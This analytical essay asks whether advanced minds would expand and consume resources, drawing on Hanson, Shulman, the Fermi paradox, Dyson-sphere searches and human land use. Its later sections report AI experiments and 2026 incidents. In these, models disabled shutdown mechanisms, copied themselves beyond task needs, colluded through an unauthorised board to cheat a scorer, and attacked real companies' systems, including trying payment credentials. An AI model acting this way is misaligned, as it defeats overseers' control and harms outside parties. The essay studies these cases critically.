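The argument requires three things. Resources must be open to whoever arrives first, because a group that had to buy every asteroid from an owner couldn't grow just by being eager. Descendants must inherit the difference in eagerness, because an eager mind's lead would fade if its copies were as likely to lose interest as anyone else's. Finally, others must be unable to stop the faster group. In the example, the slower group is larger for 46 years and could use that time to intervene.

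A falling share also does not by itself harm the 999 contented minds, since they still have everything they started with. They are in danger only if the expanding mind can gain more than it loses by taking what they have, which becomes more likely as it outgrows them.

### The leading edge

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out how selection would shape colonists spreading between the stars. He calls the stars oases and the spacecraft seeds. A seed lands, and its colony grows for a while, then uses its resources to launch new seeds. Many never arrive, for instance because they hit dust. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis when claimants arrive at a large fraction of the speed of light, so it goes to whoever lands first.

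Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches, and let A be the number it must launch for one to survive. Each colony then founds N/A new ones. Suppose that colonies at the very front launch 1,000 seeds each and that one seed in 500 survives, so each colony founds two more. Some of them could leave earlier, with only 500 seeds, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until nobody can go faster without dying out, so at a stable front

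N/A = 1

and on average only one seed from each colony founds another.

The colonists at the front therefore spend all their resources on keeping up. Sturdy seeds are extremely valuable to them. Suppose one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a journey and the danger is the same all along the route. If sturdier seeds are half as likely to be destroyed on each short stretch, about one in a million will survive. A million of them will then yield as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary seeds.

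Hanson's argument requires only that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, and that the race lasts long enough for the fastest to get ahead of the rest. The first colonists needn't have wanted any of this.

He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". Colonists in a hurry wouldn't stop to build a Dyson swarm or take a star apart if smaller projects gave a quicker return, and those who fell behind would try to catch up instead of settling down. A region that colonists passed through long ago could therefore still contain much unused matter, and even an untouched solar system like ours. This weakens the link between expanding and converting everything, because selection at the frontier favors speed and thorough conversion takes time.

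Slower colonists could come later and use what the first wave left behind. Hanson calls leaving out this possibility perhaps the most serious omission in his analysis. A second wave that started from the same place at the same time, at 79% of the speed, would cover about half the volume the first wave did.

### Patient minds

In 2012 Carl Shulman asked how much the most reckless colonists would gain. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start to spread at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could spread just as fast and start creating happy lives only when there was nowhere left to go.

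The Eudaimonians' one handicap is that their probes must carry an instruction to stop racing eventually. Any probe must already carry an AI, star maps and a huge store of technical knowledge. The extra instruction might increase this data by a billionth, and because the data would be a small part of the probe's mass, the probe might be only a trillionth slower. When the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Stray meteorites and uneven gaps between stars would affect the race far more. Even a tiny handicap would eventually be decisive in an endless universe, but the expansion of our universe puts everything beyond a few billion light-years out of reach.

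The strategy requires great self-control, since the Eudaimonians must behave much like Locusts for millions or billions of years, but a designer may be able to build this patience into a probe. The strategy also requires that settled systems be easy to defend. If latecomers could seize them, the Eudaimonians would have to keep diverting resources from happiness to weapons.

Shulman's reply suggests that expanding minds need not be ruthless, though it doesn't help minds that stay at home. If one planetary system in a million has inhabitants, a mind that leaves those systems alone gives up a millionth of its landing sites. That handicap is larger than Shulman's trillionth but still small. The planet where the expansion starts is an exception, because sparing it means a slower start.

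### Drift towards what machines need

*The convergent dynamic we missed*, an online essay, argues that selection would eventually overcome restraint even in machines that began with good goals. An AI that maintained itself would have many parts that wear out, and it would have to run the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that replace them. These parts would affect their surroundings in many ways, and those whose effects happened to help produce more of the same kind would become more common, whatever the AI was trying to achieve. The essay calls this *substrate-needs convergence*.

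Machines and people need different surroundings. Silicon melts only above 1,400 °C and chips run best in the cold, while human bodies must stay close to room temperature. According to the essay, the Earth would drift towards conditions that suit the machines and kill us, by one estimate in less than 500 years.

Temperature is a weak example because people already melt silicon without harming anyone nearby. According to the essay, a system can measure and control temperature, but the danger comes from countless subtler conditions that no system could track.

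One commenter replied that software can resist selection in ways that animals can't. It can carry checksums, which are short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. A large population of copies can also inspect one another and shut down any copy that differs. Suppose that one copy in a million has altered goals, and that two independent inspections each miss one altered copy in 1,000. Then one copy in 10¹² would be altered and pass both inspections. If a mind made one probe for each of 100 billion stars, it could expect 0.1 altered probes to pass, and a third inspection would reduce this to 0.0001. The inspections have to be independent, because copies that share the same flaw in how they inspect will all miss the same change.

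The counterargument is that correcting a flipped bit is much easier than correcting a whole industry's effects on its surroundings, and that error correction favours harmful variants that escape detection, much as pesticides favour resistant insects. But farmers control some pests for a long time and lose to others, so this is a reason to expect trouble, not proof that the machines would kill everyone. Planning is also usually much faster than selection, so a mind that understood the problem could move its factories to another planet long before 500 years had passed.

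India's cows are another proposed counterexample. People could eat them, yet most Hindus have refused to for many centuries, so a more intelligent species can apparently sustain restraint. Defenders of the essay's argument reply that people benefit from sparing cows, since cows provide milk and even a family with too little land to feed one can let it graze on other people's. They add that cows and people need nearly the same air, water and temperature. They also point out that some Indians do slaughter or export cows, whereas restraint among machines would have to be almost universal, because a group of machines that broke the rule could keep growing, while a person who eats beef stops growing at adult size.

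These are good replies, and the growth formula adds another. A taboo that lowered its followers' population growth by 0.1% a year would, after 2,000 years, leave them about one-seventh as numerous, relative to everyone else, as they would otherwise have been. This taboo has survived, so it has probably slowed its followers' growth by much less than that or brought benefits that made up for it. A taboo that puts its followers at little disadvantage can evidently last, but this example doesn't test whether one that puts them at a large disadvantage can.

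### Someone who enforces restraint

Hanson (2008) wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that whether our descendants use up their surroundings as fast as possible or disturb them as little as possible depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi lists three things that could in principle stop such competition: a world government, strong agreements among many powers, or a large enough advantage for defenders that communities could safely ignore their rivals. None of these existed when farming spread, and most people would probably not have chosen that outcome. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so they were more numerous and tended to win fights over territory.

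Assadi suggests multiplying the chances that each safeguard will be missing. If a world government has an even chance, and each of the other two safeguards has an even chance if the earlier ones fail, the probability of a future shaped by competition is at least one in eight, assuming competition always wins when all three are absent. Assadi also thinks that AI could make lasting control easier than ever before. AI systems need not age or die, they could use error correction to preserve complicated values, and their owners could reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted.

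Distance makes enforcement much harder. If a colony ten light-years from its government begins to expand at a rate of 0.6 per year, the government learns of this ten years later and can't intervene for at least another ten. By then the colony's industry has grown about 160,000-fold, and there may be many copies of it to track down. A power that wanted to prevent expansion throughout the Galaxy would therefore have to station guards at every star in advance. Stationing guards is also a kind of expansion, but they might use very little matter, and distant astronomers might see nothing unusual.

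### If one is enough, where is it?

The physicist Enrico Fermi reportedly asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The astronomer Michael Hart turned the question into an argument in 1975. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so travellers moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in a million years. Even with long stops, they would need only a small part of the ten billion years or so that the Galaxy has existed. Yet there are no aliens on Earth. Civilizations might destroy themselves or lose interest in travel, but that would explain the absence of aliens only if it were true of every civilization at every time. Hart concluded that we are probably alone in the Galaxy.

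Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by adding self-copying probes, which a single civilization could send everywhere using few resources. Hart and Tipler were in effect applying the selection argument to the sky, reasoning that since one expander would be enough and we see none, there has probably never been one nearby.

Carl Sagan and William Newman disagreed. Hanson reports that they thought warlike civilizations would destroy themselves with their own weapons, so those that lasted long enough to settle the Galaxy would be the least likely to conquer it. This is also a selection argument, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. It works only if warlike civilizations destroy themselves almost without exception, since one survivor would be enough to refute it. Sagan and Newman also doubted that anyone would use probes that copy themselves forever and consume everything. In *Homogeneous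 cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), the physicist S. Jay Olson answers that this objection applies only to probes with very primitive instructions, because a designer could specify when they should stop copying.

There may be no other civilizations. In 2018 Sandberg, Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord noted that people usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying single best guesses, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. In a simplified example, they supposed that nine such factors could each be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. A guess of 0.1 for each gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, so an empty galaxy seems almost impossible. But if all nine factors vary across that range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few very small factors can make the product tiny.

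"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses ranges from the scientific literature to estimate a 53% to 99.6% probability that we are alone in the Galaxy, and a 39% to 85% probability that we are alone in the observable universe. These figures depend heavily on how uncertain we should be about the origin of life. If we are alone, we can't learn from the sky whether advanced minds expand.

### Expanders we could not see yet

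Hanson and three co-authors proposed in 2021 that expanding civilizations, which they call *grabby aliens*, exist but that we can't see them yet. Their starting point is that we seem to have arrived early. Many stars will shine for trillions of years, and if intelligent life depends on several very unlikely steps, most of it should appear late. Our early arrival would no longer be puzzling if expanders were going to fill the universe soon, because new intelligent life can't evolve on planets they have already rebuilt.

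Their model has three quantities: how steeply the chance of a new civilization rises with time, how often expanders appear, and how fast they spread. They estimate that expanders already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe, and that we might meet some in 200 million to two billion years. These expanders must be fast, since slow ones would fill large, visible parts of our sky. The speed estimate therefore rests partly on our not having seen any, so another survey that found none wouldn't be much of a test of the model. The model also assumes that our date of arrival is typical of civilizations like ours, which is open to dispute.

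Olson models expanders as growing bubbles that appear at random, like steam in boiling water. The share of space each type takes depends mainly on how often it appears multiplied by the cube of its speed. In one of his scenarios, slow expanders move at 1% of the speed of light and are 100,000 times as common as fast ones, which move at 50%. The fast ones are 50 times as fast, and the cube of 50 is 125,000, so the two types take about equal shares. Civilizations that stay at home take up almost no space, and the more of them there are, the more room they leave for rare expanders.

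Fast expansion would also give little warning. The probes would be too thinly spread to see, so astronomers could notice only the rebuilding that follows. Suppose a civilization a billion light-years away starts rebuilding its home as soon as it launches its probes. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, we would see the rebuilding a billion years before the probes arrive if they travel at half the speed of light, but only 64 million years before if they travel at 94% of the speed of light.

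In one of Olson's scenarios, the probes move at 94% of the speed of light and matter takes 800 million years to show any visible change. Almost 99% of the universe would be full today, but rebuilt matter would be visible from only 2.5% of the places still empty. In his default scenario, the probes move at half the speed of light and the delay is 100 million years. The universe would then be 88% full, and the rebuilding would be visible from nearly everywhere. So seeing no rebuilt matter is evidence against the slower expanders but hardly any evidence against the fastest.

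An expander might even be here already but asleep until the universe is colder, as the aestivation hypothesis suggests. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy, where T is the temperature and k is a physical constant. At a tenth of the temperature, a joule pays for ten times as many erasures. Space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and may eventually be some 10³⁰ times colder, so a mind that mainly wanted to compute could gain enormously by waiting. The stars would burn some of its fuel in the meantime, but fusion converts less than 1% of hydrogen's mass into energy.

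The selection argument counts against this, because a group that used its matter immediately would keep growing and spread into the territory of those who slept. Sleepers could prevent this only by occupying every system first and leaving guards to stop anyone who woke up early or evolved later. Nobody knows whether a small garrison could hold a system against a much larger industry. No guard has interfered with our own growing industry so far, though we may still be too small to bother with.

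### Searches for waste heat

Machines that collect a star's light eventually turn nearly all of it into heat, which should be detectable as infrared light. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), when the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed searching for such machines in 1960, he meant a swarm of collectors, since a solid shell would be very unstable. Dust around a star also glows in infrared, which makes the search difficult.

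Hanson cited an early survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun, which found that matter at roughly room temperature was intercepting less than 1% of each star's light. Uppsala University's Project Hephaistos has since examined about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years. In 2024 its astronomers reported seven candidates, labelled A to G. All are small, cool stars called M dwarfs, and each seemed to give off extra infrared, as if collectors were catching 7% to 17% of its light.

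Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the stars themselves look like ordinary adult M dwarfs, and those with available spectra lack the signs of youth that usually go with so much dust. The other possible explanation was distant galaxies that happen to lie behind the stars. The infrared survey telescope WISE blurs together everything within about 6 to 12 arcseconds, so it can't separate a star from a galaxy that appears right next to it.

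The first hint came from radio surveys, in which *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) found radio sources close to A, B and G, although M dwarfs rarely give off steady radio waves. Sharper images in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) then showed that the source near G is a background galaxy with an active black hole. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checked the others by measuring whether the infrared light comes from exactly where the star is. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe D and E and found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star, at least a hundred times farther from the star than a Dyson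 swarm would appear.

| Candidate | Starlight apparently caught | What astronomers have found |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | A radio source that suggests a background galaxy |
| B | 7% | Strong evidence of a background galaxy |
| C | 14% | Strong evidence of a background galaxy |
| D | 16% | A background galaxy, seen by Webb |
| E | 8% | A background galaxy, seen by Webb |
| F | 17% | No sign of another source so far |
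| G | 13% | A background galaxy, seen in radio images |

Only candidates F and I still lack a likely explanation. Candidate I is one of three weaker ones that the astronomers added later. This gives little reason to expect collectors there, because Ren and colleagues also found no obvious sign of contamination for D and E, and Webb later detected galaxies behind both.

The original search team expected only two or three such coincidences. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds, and they applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer infrared wavelengths. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some stars may have got into that group only because a galaxy behind them made them look brighter. The same rate applied to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. This is probably too many, since other checks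 would have caught some of them, but it shows that seven could easily arise by chance.

The search covered five million stars, a tiny part of the Galaxy, so it could easily have missed a lone builder elsewhere. It is much more informative about an expander that settled most of the Galaxy and surrounded the stars it reached.

Astronomers have also looked for whole galaxies that glow with waste heat. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026) describes one result in which none of about three million galaxies stood out. The astronomer Brian Lacki concluded that civilizations using the power of an entire galaxy effectively don't exist in the observable universe. But the result rules out only galaxies in which very cold collectors of starlight hide all the stars. A 2015 search for warmer collectors could exclude only galaxies where the collectors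 caught more than about 50–80% of the starlight, because ordinary dusty galaxies are also bright in the infrared.

A search that finds no glowing galaxies still limits how common they can be. If a fraction f of galaxies glowed, the chance of finding none among N of them would be (1 − f)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/N. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses this rule to set its limits. For three million galaxies, the upper limit is one in a million. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) uses a different method and reaches a similar limit for civilizations that give off radio waves on the scale of a galaxy.

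The rule treats every galaxy as a separate test, which is reasonable if civilizations don't expand beyond their own galaxy. But an expander that crossed between galaxies might rebuild millions of neighbouring ones. Lacki's search covered galaxies like ours out to about 2.3 billion light-years, so for such expanders it is little more than a single test of our own region.

### What an empty sky leaves open

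These searches count against an expander that reached our part of the universe long ago and surrounded most of the stars. They can't distinguish between several other possibilities, although future evidence might.

| Possibility | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Nobody else exists | Signs that life hardly ever begins |
| Others exist but stay small or turn inward | Signs of a very old civilization that has not spread |
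| Expanders are fast and still far away | Rebuilt galaxies at great distances |
| A wave passed by and left most matter unused | Abandoned mines, or a shortage of whatever supports the fastest growth |
| Sleepers or guards already hold the stars | Interference when someone else starts to expand |

Only the second possibility would be reassuring about advanced minds in general, because it would mean that many had the chance to expand and none did. Even then, we couldn't tell whether they chose to hold back or someone stopped them.

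## What humans and present AI systems do

Earth is the only planet we know of that its inhabitants have rebuilt. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) estimates the weight of everything people have made and still use, most of which is concrete and gravel. In 1900 it was about 35 billion tonnes, or 3% of the dry weight of all living things. It has recently doubled about every 20 years, and it passed the dry weight of living things, at about 1.1 trillion tonnes, in 2020, give or take six years. If we include the water in living things, the date moves to about 2037.

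This is slow compared with the ten or eleven months in Binder's model, but it can't continue for long either. At this rate, human-made things would outweigh the Earth's crust in about 500 years.

Population growth accounts for only part of the increase in the mass of human-made things. Between 1900 and 2020, the population grew about fivefold and that mass grew about 31-fold, so the amount per person rose more than sixfold, from roughly 22 tonnes to 140.

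Hardly any of this material came from living things. As Elhacham and colleagues point out, people made it mostly from rock and minerals, which are far more plentiful. Yet since farming began, people have reduced the mass of the world's plants from about two trillion tonnes to one trillion. The crops they grow weigh only about ten billion tonnes. People cleared forests mostly for the land and the sunlight that fell on it. According to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, livestock production occupies more than a quarter of the world's land surface. People have altered 70% of the land that plants could cover, according to *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis.

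The same review estimates that the world's vertebrates weighed about 300 million tonnes 11,000 years ago, when there were about four million people. By 2015 they weighed 1,850 million tonnes, of which 76% was domesticated animals, 23% was humans and 1% was wildlife. These figures leave out seals, sea lions, amphibians and birds. The total had therefore grown sixfold, while the mass of wild animals had fallen by roughly 94%. The starting figure is very uncertain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people have relied too heavily on one early estimate of it. If there were more large wild animals than that estimate allows, wild animals lost even more mass and the total grew less.

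In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent strips resources from the regions it doesn't care about and remakes the ones it does. People have done both. *Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya* reports that in Kenya's rangelands, the numbers of 18 common wild species fell by an average of 68% between 1977 and 2016, while the number of sheep and goats rose by 76%.

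### Harm without malice

Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, though many people care about them and hardly anyone wants them gone. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example on the If Anyone Builds It website to show how a species can suffer without having an enemy. People want the land chimpanzees live on and the wood from their forests. People already have plenty of territory, but they take the chimpanzees' forest too because they can have both.

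Some of the harm is more direct. According to *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* (2026), people in the region ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, and hunting with guns is a growing threat to primates. The hunters also bear the animals no malice and kill them for food or money.

The chimpanzee example is a good argument against the idea that only a hostile mind would harm us. It is weaker as a forecast because humanity is not one agent. A person who loves chimpanzees usually can't stop a logging company, but a single powerful mind that cared about them could leave the forest standing. The chimpanzees' fate is therefore closer to what might happen to us among many competing minds.

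The other reason is the cost of protecting wildlife. *Financing Nature* (2020), a report by the Paulson Institute and two partners, estimated that the world spends $124–143 billion a year on protecting biodiversity. That is about 0.15% of everything the world produces, or more than a million times the billionth share that Greenblatt thinks a mind would lose by sparing us. Wildlife is still declining despite this spending. People and wild animals compete for the same land, so protecting wildlife properly would require a large part of what people use. A mind with a whole solar system could protect the Earth with a far smaller share. The human record shows that mild concern often fails when acting on it means giving up a lot, as we would expect from Theorem 3, but it is weak evidence about what happens when acting on it means giving up almost nothing.

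### What has held people back

Women had an average of about five children in the 1960s and have a little over two now. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Birth rates fell even though people were becoming better able to feed a large family, because they had other plans for their time and money and contraception let them act on those plans. Concern for wildlife had little to do with the decline.

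Natural selection has always favoured organisms that leave many descendants, yet it produced humans, who often stop at two children. This counts against the idea that a capable mind will copy itself as often as it can. But it also shows that a process that rewards one thing can produce minds that want other things, which should worry anyone who expects an AI to want what its training rewarded. Having fewer children has not led people to use fewer resources, because consumption per person has kept rising.

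Governments have given legal protection to about 17% of the world's land, some of which people could profitably farm, log or mine. Legal protection alone often isn't enough to preserve wildlife. *Underperformance of African Protected Area Networks* (2014) reports that the total mass of large mammals was about a quarter of what the land could support in Zambia's national parks, and about 6% in the surrounding game management areas. Across parks, management areas and large game ranches, places with support from charities or private investors had 1,592 kilograms of wild hoofed animals per square kilometre, compared with 233 elsewhere. Some of that difference may arise because donors prefer places that still have animals. Even so, protection depends on people who want the animals enough to pay for guards and fences.

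People sometimes pay to save a species that is of almost no use to them. By 1987 only 27 California condors were left, and conservationists had taken all of them into captivity. There are now more than 500, after decades of breeding and release that cost tens of millions of dollars. This is a very clear case of people showing restraint because of their values. But they gave up relatively little, since condors need carrion and open country, and no large industry had to close.

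Whales are a more mixed case. Most countries gave up commercial whaling in the 1980s, and many people cared about whales by then. But whalers had already killed most of the large ones, and petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil. If whales had still been the best source of lamp oil, countries might have given up whaling much later or not at all.

Nobody has taken Mercury apart because nobody knows how. Most of the matter in the solar system is safe from us for the same reason, so we can't count leaving it alone as restraint. This makes it hard to infer what people would do with much greater power from what they have done so far. They have spared some things they could have taken, usually when they gave up little by doing so, but they have also turned most of the habitable land to their own purposes without anyone deciding that they should.

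### Experiments on shutdown and copying

Present AI systems are a different kind of evidence, since experimenters can put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) tested models on a few simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. Several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish, even when instructed not to interfere with it. In some versions of the experiment, a model disabled the mechanism in up to 97% of runs.

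Resistance to shutdown depended heavily on how clearly and strongly the instruction to allow it was phrased, and on whether the prompt encouraged the model to think about its own survival. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it came in the system prompt, even though that is where developers put their standing instructions.

The models' behavior resembles that of Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off, but it may have a different cause. The models had orders to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and they could not obey both. A model that training had rewarded for finishing tasks might put the first order ahead of the second without any general preference for staying on. The sensitivity to wording supports this reading, though the resistance is a problem for operators whatever its cause.

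Whether AI systems could copy themselves is also a separate question from whether they would. Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute built *RepliBench* to test the skills an AI would need to copy itself and keep the copies running. The models were instructed to try. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. It could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves, but models still struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running for long periods. Those results are from early 2025, and newer models are much more capable.

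*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves without being directly told to. It gave 21 models realistic jobs, such as running enough copies of a service to handle changing demand, and sometimes added a threat of termination. More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to copy themselves beyond what the job required. Copying was an obvious move, because the agents had the tools for it and a problem that copies would help solve. The experiment therefore shows that models can take more than a task needs when it is easy to do so, but not that they want to be numerous.

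### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had used an unauthorised shared message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days working out how to make the scoring software accept it.

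According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Some that expected to fail anyway took risks to help the others, which a mind mainly concerned with its own survival would have little reason to do. At least one agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious.

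The task was bounded, because a test has a top score. The agents kept going because they weren't sure they had reached it, much like the AI that guards its red car. Their narrow aim did little to protect Hugging Face, whose computers happened to be useful for achieving it.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models attacked real companies' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Their instructions also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task.

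The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which at one point needed a phone number to register an email address. To pay for the number, it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for online payment services. When this failed, it found a free email provider and carried on with the exercise. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale, since nobody had told the model to seek money. But the model stopped seeking it once it had a free alternative, whereas an agent set on accumulating wealth would have continued.

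Anthropic then reran parts of these episodes with changes. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did, although it became more willing to admit that it might cause harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model had stopped on its own after realising that its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

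In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. They always stated beforehand, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to how often they would attack real systems.

All these conclusions about motives depend heavily on what the agents wrote while they worked. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI, concentrated on a single week and could not question the main model involved. noze adds that 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked material. Anthropic at first accepted its models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation, and later said it should have been more cautious. In a wider search of 481 million transcripts, it found no other incident as serious, but it was looking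 for signs of internet access, so it might have missed a model that hoarded something inside its test environment.

As far as anyone can tell, the agents took what they needed for a task and did not try to accumulate more. This distinction made little difference to the systems' owners. It would matter more with a capable agent on a long task, because an agent that takes only what its task needs will eventually stop, even if it does a lot of damage first.

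### Whether trained values carry over

Developers can try to give a model concerns that outweigh its task, like the values that keep Thorstad from robbing banks. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this on older Claude models. Training a model directly on situations like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test, but not its results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the training cases were quite different from the test. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why.

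This is some evidence that a model can learn a concern general enough to apply in unfamiliar situations, and that explaining the reasons for good behaviour works better than repeated training on examples. It also weakens the claim that training can only produce superficial changes. But the main result is still a test score on fictional dilemmas. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

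Before the summer's incidents, for example, Anthropic had audited its models ahead of release, but none of its tests had combined mixed signals about whether the systems were real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic later found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test the models had not trained on, so training can reduce the problem. The gap between training and use is far wider for the question of whether a mind would spare a planet, because no developer can place a model in a situation where it really could dismantle the Earth and see what it does. Developers would have to rely on a concern learned in small cases holding in an enormous one.

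### The Riemann hypothesis without the catastrophe

One of the oldest examples in this debate, which has now had a kind of trial, is Minsky's AI that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares retell it, the AI consumes the Earth to build supercomputers that can search through proofs more efficiently. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a version in which the AI converts the whole solar system.

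On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account, in which he set the direction by combining two ideas and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct within a day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

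Alpöge did not disclose how much computing it took. In *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), the Grey Enlightenment blogger guessed that it was at least 1,000 times what he had used on a smaller problem, which cost him $1,300. Even a million times his $1,300 would be $1.3 billion, less than a large data centre can cost.

Minsky's machine would take the Earth for hardware because it was searching through proofs, but blind search gains very little from more hardware. If a machine tries every possible string written in an alphabet of 50 symbols, a computer a trillion trillion times as large would let it check proofs only about 14 symbols longer. Claude and Alpöge needed good ideas much more than extra hardware. Expansion would also have been slow. Alpöge's timeline runs for about six weeks, from an earlier result in October to the finished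 argument, and even an industry that doubled every month would have grown less than threefold in that time. Like Gallow's AI that has to fetch the milk, an AI in a hurry to prove the theorem would have done better to start on the task than to expand first.

The task also had an end that was easy to recognise. Dozens of people compiled the proof, and several independent programs checked it. Each check took some effort and reduced the remaining doubt. After a few checks nobody saw any point in adding more, so the task stayed small.

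A failed attempt is in some ways better evidence. In August 2026, staff at Anthropic asked Claude to work on the hypothesis, but Claude couldn't settle it. More computing might have helped, so this was closer to Minsky's example. Claude instead offered to write up a partial result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the work.

All of this is weak evidence about how a mind that maximizes something would behave. Claude had no way to turn the Earth into computers, so its not doing so isn't a sign of restraint. People chose the problem, supplied the processors and could have stopped the work at any time. Nobody had built Claude to care about the proof above everything else.

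Some people found the proof alarming. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that this was the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, argued that skill in mathematics has much in common with skill in AI research, so AIs might soon be able to improve themselves rapidly. Only days earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035. Both men were worried about what AIs will soon be able to do, and the AI's good behavior while producing this proof does not address that worry.

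A different goal would also have removed the stopping point. An AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible would have started on another as soon as it finished this one, and it could always have used more computers. An AI that had to settle one particular statement, whatever resources that took, could also have kept using more computers if the statement turned out to have no proof.
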